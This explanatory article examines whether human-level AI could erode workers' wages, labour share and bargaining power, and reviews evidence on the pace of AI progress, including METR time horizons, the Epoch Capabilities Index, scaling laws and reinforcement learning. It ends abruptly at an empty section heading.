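# Could human-level AI cost humanity its economic standing, and will AI keep improving quickly?

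## What is the argument, and what is at stake?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all economically valuable work about as well as a skilled person. No system can do that yet, least of all in physical work, but several AI companies have said they intend to build one. Most households live mainly on wages, so such a system would affect far more people than its makers and customers. As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the major AI companies, as Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, noted in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Yet the effects on jobs and pay have so far been fairly small, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

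### The case for a threat

The argument that human-level AI would endanger people's economic position has five premises:

1. AI systems get better at useful work every year.
2. They get better faster than people do.
3. Nothing known stops the improvement at or below the human level.
4. Systems that match people would be cheap and numerous.
5. People whose work nobody needs lose income and bargaining power.

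If all five premises hold, human-level AI plausibly threatens what people can earn, their share of total income and the leverage that comes from being needed. Premises 1 to 3 are a forecast about technology, and premises 4 and 5 are mostly economics. One can consistently accept the forecast and reject the economics, or the reverse, and much public argument about AI and jobs goes wrong by failing to separate the two.

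Amodei accepts most of the argument. He says more than a decade of evidence supports scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. If they hold for another year or two, he expects what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks such systems may substitute for human thinking more generally than any earlier technology did, and could leave the economy stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality. He is cautious about the last step, lasting job loss, which he calls a "decent possibility". He also sells the technology, which gives him an early view of it and a reason to talk up its power.

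Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who previously headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave the boldest statement of premise 4 in the Hinton Lectures of November 2026. He argued that the world could soon contain billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. Running that many agents would take hardware, and *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together manage about 10^21. By those estimates, the computers could run somewhere between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The comparison is crude, since software may need far fewer operations than a brain does. Still, it shows that how numerous AI agents become depends on how many more chips people build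 and how efficient the programs become, not just on how clever the agents are.

The forecast half of the argument relies on exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant factor in each period. Suppose a machine's ability starts at 1 and doubles every year, while a skilled person's is 500. After six years the machine has reached 64, about an eighth of the human level, and looks harmless. After nine it has reached 512. On an ordinary chart, the curve stays near the bottom for most of that time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000), so the same growth makes a straight line. The line bends upward if the growth rate rises and flattens if it falls.

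So an observer can't predict much about how soon a doubling quantity will catch up from the fact that it is far behind. But if the doubling had stopped for good in year seven, the machine would have stayed at about a quarter of the human level, and the chart up to that year would have looked exactly the same. Even if computing power keeps doubling, the amount of useful work may not double with it.

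In January 2026, Amodei said that if the exponential continues, "which is not certain", AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). By September, he thought AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI had begun helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

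### Stall, ceiling, or people stay valuable

Critics resist the argument in three quite different ways, and evidence against one of them often leaves the others untouched.

Some people reject premise 1 as a claim about the coming years because they expect progress to stall when chips, electricity, data or ideas run short. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reports that some researchers think a few more years of training larger models on more data will be enough to reach human-level AI, while others think it needs fundamentally new approaches. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, has long argued that language models alone will not produce it. Only a permanent stall would remove the threat, since a stall of five or ten years would just postpone it.

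Others reject premise 3 because they expect a ceiling, a level of ability that no amount of extra computing or better methods can exceed. Some activities clearly have no such ceiling near human ability. The best chess programs, for example, play far better than the best human. A ceiling is more plausible where the world itself is unpredictable. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. To protect wages, however, the ceiling would have to be clearly below the level of skilled human work. Machines that only matched people could still be cheap and numerous, so the economic half of the argument would still hold.

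The remaining critics can accept the whole forecast but deny premise 5. They hold that people stay economically valuable even beside machines that match them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) argued that AI will greatly amplify what people can do, and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He allows that recursive self-improvement might break the pattern of earlier technologies. Amodei says this process is starting to happen, and Christiano expects the automation of AI research to bring much faster gains within a year or two, so they disagree with Narayanan less than their conclusions suggest.

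In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith points out that after centuries of automation, people perform a much wider variety of tasks than they used to. Nobody worked in digital media marketing in 1950, for example. Smith also relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a producer who is worse at everything can still have a place making whatever requires it to give up the least of other goods. The historical record is evidence for his view, but it concerns machines that each took over some tasks and could not learn the new ones. Smith raises this objection himself, writing that many people think AI, with help from robotics, could learn to do anything a person can.

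Amodei has also made arguments for this side. Fortune (2026) reported in May that he had invoked the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law. The Jevons paradox is the observation that making something more efficient can raise total demand for it. Amdahl's law is a rule from computing that a system runs no faster than its slowest part. If AI does most of a job, the part left to a person becomes the slow part, which makes it valuable. But he added that AI is moving faster than past technologies, and in a note to his June essay he suggested that the pace may overwhelm both the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage.

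Another objection concerns premise 4. A machine might be able to do a job, but running it could cost more than employing the person who does the job now. Restrepo bases his whole analysis on this difference between what is feasible and what is worth doing.

### What counts as human-level

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, means roughly the same as human-level AI, but its definition varies. Older ideas of AGI included physical tasks. As it became clear that robots would keep struggling with laundry and doorknobs, common definitions narrowed to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Definitions also tend to be vague about cost. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, asked whether a system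 must be available at a particular price to count as human-level. It also warned against setting the bar too high, since it would matter little if a few diners insisted on human waiters.

| Definition | Physical work | Standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Not specified | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind's levels (2023) | Excluded | A scale, from unskilled people to better than every skilled person | Not specified |
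| METR | Excluded | Expert, including projects that take months | Not specified |
| Restrepo | Included | Can replicate all work that people do | Kept separate |
| Expert surveys described by AI Impacts | Included | Better than human workers at every task | Must be cheaper than people |

Other definitions are based on results rather than ability, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual world economic growth. Still others score mental abilities one at a time. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes a test of ten such abilities on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57%, where 100% is the human level. It came close to people in writing and mathematics but fell far short in memory and speed. Todd doubts that even a full score would be enough, because some abilities are hard to test. For a question about wages, a definition based on work is more useful. The standard here is a "skilled person",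 and premise 4 deals with cost.

The economic effects of AI depend heavily on whether it can do physical work. Korinek and colleagues model the United States up to 2030 and let AI take over only cognitive work, the kind done by managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers. In their extreme scenario, pay in those occupations ends 11.5% below where it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations, such as construction, ends 34% above. Displaced office workers can move into these other occupations, although an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. Capable robots, which the model leaves out, would reduce or eliminate this option.

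### Wage, share and bargaining power

Economic standing is what people can earn by working, the part of total income that goes to workers (the labour share), and the bargaining power that comes from being needed. One of these can rise while another falls.

In a hypothetical economy, ten workers produce 100 units a year. The workers receive 60 of them, or 6 each, and the owners of machines receive 40. AI then raises output to 300 units, of which the workers receive 90, or 9 each. Each worker now earns 50% more than before, but labour's share of output has fallen from 60% to 30%.

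Workers' bargaining power can fall further than you would infer from either number. Suppose that in the original economy the machines need operators. If all ten workers walk out, production stops and 100 units are lost. Once AI can run everything, a walkout loses only the 90 units that the workers themselves add, and the other 210 are still produced. Restrepo's model has a similar structure, in which computing power and human skill can multiply each other before human-level AI but only add together afterwards. In the long run of his model, average wages end above their earlier level, while the labour share goes to zero as computing power keeps growing. The wage result is guaranteed only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, a condition that Fortune (2026) quotes, so it may not hold if land or energy also runs short.

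The American scenarios show a milder form of the same split. In the extreme one, the economy in 2030 is about a third larger than it would have been without AI, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the same model, puts output in that scenario at $44.4 trillion. Workers' 45% share is about $20 trillion, almost exactly what they would have received from 60% of the smaller economy without AI. Average pay rises, but fewer people have jobs, and nearly all of the extra output goes to owners of capital.

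"Will AI lower wages?" is too narrow a question. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes experts who expect near-complete automation but still expect people to take part in the economy, perhaps only as owners of capital and as consumers. People in that position might be comfortable, but they would have no labor to withhold.

### What "plausibly" requires

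The conclusion is that human-level AI *plausibly* threatens people's economic standing, which is a much weaker claim than that it will. If a reader gives each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. This is a fair reason not to treat the outcome as settled, but people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than 3% a year. Mild doubts about every premise are therefore not enough to make the risk low enough to ignore. A critic would have to show that at least one premise is very improbable.

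Many economists have taken roughly this position. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement calling for preparation, signed in July 2026 by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Axios reported that the number of signatories was approaching 2,000 within days. The wording is conditional: AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years, and this "could" transform the economy. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, who is on leave from the University of Virginia and at Anthropic, argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

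Silicon Canals reports that the signatories include LeCun and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu's published estimate of AI's effect on the economy is slightly below even the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI. His signature is consistent with that estimate, because a person can expect small effects and still think large ones likely enough to prepare for.

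Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They also point out that the quiet labour market of 2026 is equally consistent with AI's effects staying small and with the first years of a far larger change.

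## How fast are AI capabilities improving?

Testing premise 1, that AI systems get better at useful work every year, requires a way to measure improvement. A single exam is useful only for a while, because models tend to go from failing most of it to scoring nearly perfectly within a few years, and after that the exam can't distinguish between them. METR avoids this problem by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many exams into one index. Both measures show rapid improvement that sped up during 2024, though both are less reliable than their charts suggest.

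### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires skilled programmers and times them on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take from a few seconds to about 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives some examples. The easiest tasks are ones like answering a factual question about a programming language. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, without losing any of its functions, takes about eight hours. Fixing the control software of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip takes about 30.

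METR then sets an AI model the same tasks and records which ones it completes. Models pass most of the short tasks and fail most of the long ones, but there is no clean cut-off. A model may fail at something a person does in ten minutes and succeed at something that takes five hours. So METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success at each task length, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In symbols:

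P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time people take on the task, and β measures how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the probability is 80%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

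METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes. Those two points determine the whole curve. Each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by about a third, so it would have roughly a 70% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour one.

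The hours in these figures measure how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model runs. METR tests only self-contained tasks that are easy to score, so a model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a programmer does in 12 hours. The human times also come from generally skilled programmers who are new to the problem. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster.

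### From one hour to 27

When METR published its first chart in March 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

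With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year, and with a 3.6-month doubling time it grows about tenfold. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 11 and the faster one by about 100. If the trend holds, a horizon of 27 hours would reach four working weeks (160 hours) in nine months at the faster rate and eighteen months at the slower one.

The two endpoints alone give a rough check. Going from one hour to 27 is 4.75 doublings, and the two publications are 20 months apart, so each doubling took about 4.2 months. That is a bit slower than METR's figure, but METR measured the endpoints on different sets of tasks and based its own estimate on many more models.

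The estimated doubling time depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied yearly growth from about tenfold to about seventeenfold. METR attributed the changes in its horizon estimates mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. The figure of "about 3.6 months" is therefore best read as around three or four months.

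Even doubling every four months is much faster than doubling every seven. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate does not yet show this slowdown.

### Saturation, and a scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which developers score and compare AI systems. Lee follows the scores on one called MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that researchers published in 2020, covering subjects from history to astronomy. The best model at the time, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, where random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. The benchmark had saturated, meaning the best models all scored too close to the maximum for anyone to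 rank them, and AI companies stopped reporting results on it.

Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, then helped create a much harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, which came out in early 2025. The best model at its release scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the leader, Google's Gemini 3.1, scored 44.7%, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The use of tools makes that score only loosely comparable with the earlier ones, but the top scores have risen much of the way to 100% in about two years.

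MMLU scores rose by less than four points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, while METR's horizon went from minutes to hours over roughly the same period. A flattening score on an old test is therefore poor evidence that progress has stalled. A steep rise on a new test isn't good evidence of acceleration either, because scores on any test rise fastest in the middle of the range.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together. It uses the same S-shaped curve as METR:

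score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If *a* is 1 for two benchmarks and an older model scores 50% on the easier one, its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. It scores 12% on the harder one, so by the formula that benchmark is two units more difficult. A newer model scores 88% on the harder benchmark, which puts its capability two units above that benchmark's difficulty and four units above the older model's capability. Nobody has to run the newer model on the easier benchmark, where it would score 98%, about the same as other recent systems. With enough overlapping results, Epoch AI can compare models from different years that share no benchmark.

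The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, but that doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The table compares four OpenAI models, using horizons from Lee and index scores from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | ECI (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | 119 (104 to 122) |
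| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 (115 to 133) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142 (140 to 144) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 (fixed) |

Naam cites a rule of thumb that each five-point gain in ECI corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. By the rule of thumb, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's result. Models without reasoning have gained only 6 points a year.

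### Evidence that the pace rose

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with the speed-up starting around April 2024. It found a smaller speed-up of 40% in METR's data, starting around October 2024.

People easily see bends in noisy charts, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the claim of acceleration more rigorously. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve only to data from before a cut-off date, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, and repeated this with a later cut-off. It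 also prepared the data in four different ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can seem to progress faster.

On three of the four measures, a single straight line fit the data poorly. Two lines fit best, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast. These fits don't show what caused the jump, because developers changed several things about how they train and run models within the same few months.

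WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fit its results best. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and provides no outside tools, and developers have not been training models for that setting. The data also included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break might have been hard to detect. The exception is still a reason for caution, because the three measures that did speed up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and AI companies have worked hardest. The evidence for acceleration is therefore stronger for checkable work than for AI capabilities in general.

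In autumn 2026, METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's benchmark progress over the latest year matched its progress over the previous two years combined. METR had unusually good access, but outsiders can't check much of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which can double a company's pace without doubling the field's.

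### How far off could the figures be?

METR's estimates are least reliable for the models that attract the most attention. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit, and its 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes Joel Becker of METR as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

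The figures also depend on how the data are analysed. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The correction is small compared with a tenfold yearly gain, but because the mistake raised the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones, it would have made the trend look steeper than it is.

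The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks, but they are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Timing two people on each of fifty such tasks would cost at least $800,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to take part. For its November update, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These harder tasks should make the 27-hour figure more reliable than the 12-hour figure was in February, although estimated task lengths are less reliable than timed ones.

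In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data to test how much errors in the human times matter. METR normally averages the times of the people who completed a task and treats the result as exact. This ignores the people who tried and failed, and it hides that some averages come from only a few attempts. For tasks that nobody completed, METR used a rough estimate. Counting the failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all too high or all too low, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

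If the newest result of 27 hours is off by a factor of 2.3, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so even an error this large makes little difference to when a model reaches a given horizon.

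An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error. METR may have given its harder tasks to more able programmers. If so, the programmers' times would understate how long those tasks take an ordinary skilled person, recent models' horizons would be too low, and true growth would be faster than METR reports. METR has not released the data needed to settle this.

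Some critics think the main problem is the 50% success standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls it a low bar and points out that models have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at 80% success, and more at 95%. He is right that the level of the time horizon depends heavily on the standard. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 95% horizon of about five minutes, compared with 12 hours at 50%. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the 95% horizon, at least where checking the output is slow.

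The curve is not very trustworthy at that end, however. As METR (2026) explained, it has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks but not at short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can fall. The stricter standard also affects the horizon's length more than its growth rate. Marcus accepts that the 80% chart has the same general shape. The tenfold gap between Opus 4.6's two horizons amounts to about a year of growth at the November rate, so models should reach a given milestone at 80% success about a year after they reach it at 50%.

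### Does capability have a unit?

Even perfectly accurate scores would only rank models, not establish how much better one is than another, because nobody knows what counts as an equal step in ability. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a horizon of about six hours, and two months later Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours. Measured in hours, that increase was as large as all the progress from GPT-2, which could manage two-second tasks, to GPT-5.2, but it was only one of about fourteen doublings since GPT-2. Both descriptions fit the same data, so whether progress looks explosive or steady depends on which measure is used.

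The ECI has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. It treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, because its logistic formula spaces them that way. A different S-shaped formula might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. In addition, benchmark designers target tasks that current models can almost do, so a change in how people write tests could look like a change in the pace of AI progress. This could affect both the ECI and METR's horizon, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent measurements would be.

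Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether equal multiples of human time are equally hard for AI. They used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and let the data determine how difficulty rises with task length instead of assuming a straight line. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises about as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models crossed most of this easy range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024. The easy range may have made progress in those years look faster than it was, but it can't account for the growth in time horizons from 40 minutes to 27 hours since then.

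The lack of a natural unit for capability is only a limited problem for the economic argument. Whether AI reaches the human level depends on which tasks it can complete, and that question needs only an ordering. Working time is also a unit that employers pay for. If a model goes from completing one-hour jobs to completing ten-hour jobs, the wages attached to each job are ten times larger, whether or not the model is "ten times as capable" in some deeper sense. This reasoning assumes that test results carry over to paid work, but in METR's newest tests, models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment.

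The objection is stronger against forecasts of when AI will get there, because those require extending a trend line, and several lines fit the past data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results. All four match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. Epoch AI similarly found that several upward-bending curves predicted the ECI and METR's time horizon about as well as the pair of straight lines did.

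## What produces the gains?

How long AI keeps improving at its present pace depends on what drives the improvement. Developers can train a model with more computing power, find better training methods, have the model practise on problems that a computer can score, or let it work longer on each question. Since about 2025 they have also used AI to do part of the research, which could speed up the other four kinds of improvement.

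### Training compute

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to write code, solve science problems and act as a helpful assistant, as Jared Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 study that made scaling laws widely known.

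The error a model makes in pretraining is its loss, the average of −ln(p), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. At one quarter, its loss would be 1.39. A scaling law describes how loss falls as training grows. In its simplest form:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

*C* is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. *E* is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. *A* sets the size of the removable error, and α sets how quickly extra compute reduces it.

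Each equal reduction in removable error multiplies the compute needed by a larger factor than the last. Suppose α is 0.1 and the removable error starts at 1. Reducing it to 0.9 takes 2.9 times as much compute. Going from 0.9 to 0.8 multiplies compute by a further 3.2, and the next three steps of 0.1 multiply it by 3.8, 4.7 and 6.2. Halving the removable error therefore takes about a thousand times the original compute.

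Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Developers achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. In the example above, fivefold growth cuts the removable error by about 15% each year.

Nobody has a formula for predicting abilities from loss, though. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported that when the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it "started producing groundbreaking results" on open problems in mathematics. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a loss of roughly 0.82, so a small drop in loss came with a very large gain in ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this account but doubts that the lower loss caused the jump, since so much else about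 the models was improving at the same time. A scaling law gives good reason to expect that a bigger model will predict text better, but much less guidance about which jobs it will be able to do.

### Better methods

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a made-up example to show how AI companies probably measure it. A company trains one model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It then uses the scaling law for its 2025 methods to work out how much compute those methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. If they would have needed 10^26 operations, the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient.

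Outsiders can't see the companies' internal curves, so they compare finished models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put models on a common scale of capability and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level fell about sixfold a year. Multiplying this by fivefold annual growth in training compute gives 30-fold annual growth in "effective compute", the compute a developer would have needed with the old methods.

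Epoch AI describes AI progress as "dominated by scale", but on these two estimates, scale accounts for slightly less than half of the yearly growth in effective compute, in logarithmic terms. Kaplan goes further, saying that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Many of the models used far fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

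This number is surprisingly low. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Three years of fivefold annual growth would bring that to about 2.5 × 10^27 by spring 2026, at least 25 times what most of the Claude models used. Other developers may well have trained larger models, so the fivefold trend could still hold for the largest training runs, but a company evidently didn't have to keep up with it to compete with the best.

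If outsiders overestimate a model's compute, they also underestimate the contribution of better methods. Suppose they believe compute rose 25-fold over two years and better methods gave another 36-fold gain, for 900-fold growth in effective compute. If compute actually rose only fivefold, better methods must have contributed a 180-fold gain, or about 13-fold a year instead of sixfold. This correction applies only if the overestimate grew over time, because overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would not change the growth rates.

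Scale still matters. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Many better methods also bring large gains only in big training runs. Another of Davidson's made-up examples involves mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. It saves about 10% in a small run but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. Some of what analysts credit to clever methods is therefore due to scale. The claim that scale dominates is easier to defend if "scale" includes all of a company's computing, not just the final training run.

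### Practice on checkable tasks

Kaplan compared the pretraining loss of several models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 reported these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well, but o1 scored 15.5 AECI points higher. If AECI and ECI points are about the same size, that gap equals more than a year of progress at the current rate. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but still scored well below o3. The difference came from what OpenAI did after pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning.

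Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning. There is some doubt about the loss figures because OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text and changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the flat stretch is an artefact. But Anthropic's own measurements show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3, so pretraining had not reached its limit.

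In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. This works best on tasks a program can easily check, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. In a simple version, a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and each attempt changes the model in proportion to how far its score is from the average. If 10 of 100 attempts succeed, the average is 0.1, so each success counts for +0.9 and each failure for −0.1. If all 100 succeed or all 100 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing.

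The useful problems for training are those the model sometimes solves. As the model improves, developers have to keep finding harder problems and reliable ways to score them. Harder problems also usually take longer. A ten-hour attempt produces only one score, as a ten-minute attempt does, but uses perhaps 60 times as much computation.

Developers have also been able to scale up reinforcement learning faster than their total compute because it started as a small share. If a developer uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning, it can increase reinforcement learning a hundredfold while only doubling its total compute. Another hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about 50. So after a few years of very fast growth, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total compute. If it was the main cause of the faster progress since 2024, some of that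 speed may be temporary.

### More computing at the time of use

A developer can also improve results without changing the model, by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. Reasoning models do this by writing intermediate steps. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next one, so it can divide a problem into parts, find mistakes and try other approaches. Reinforcement learning makes the extra computation more useful because it trains the model to produce long chains of steps that help solve the problem.

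Another method is to run many attempts and keep the best one. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 10 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Doubling to 20 attempts raises it to 88%, but doubling again to 40 raises it only to 98.5%. Extra attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem on any single attempt, and they help much less when nobody can tell which answer is right, as is common in ordinary work.

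A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but these gains require extra computing that someone has to pay for every time the model does a job. If a model needs a hundred times the usual computing to match a skilled person, it may reach human level in a test well before it is cheap enough to use for real work. This weakens the premise that human-level systems would be cheap and numerous, at least at first. Better methods and chips then bring the price down.

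### METR's study of Anthropic

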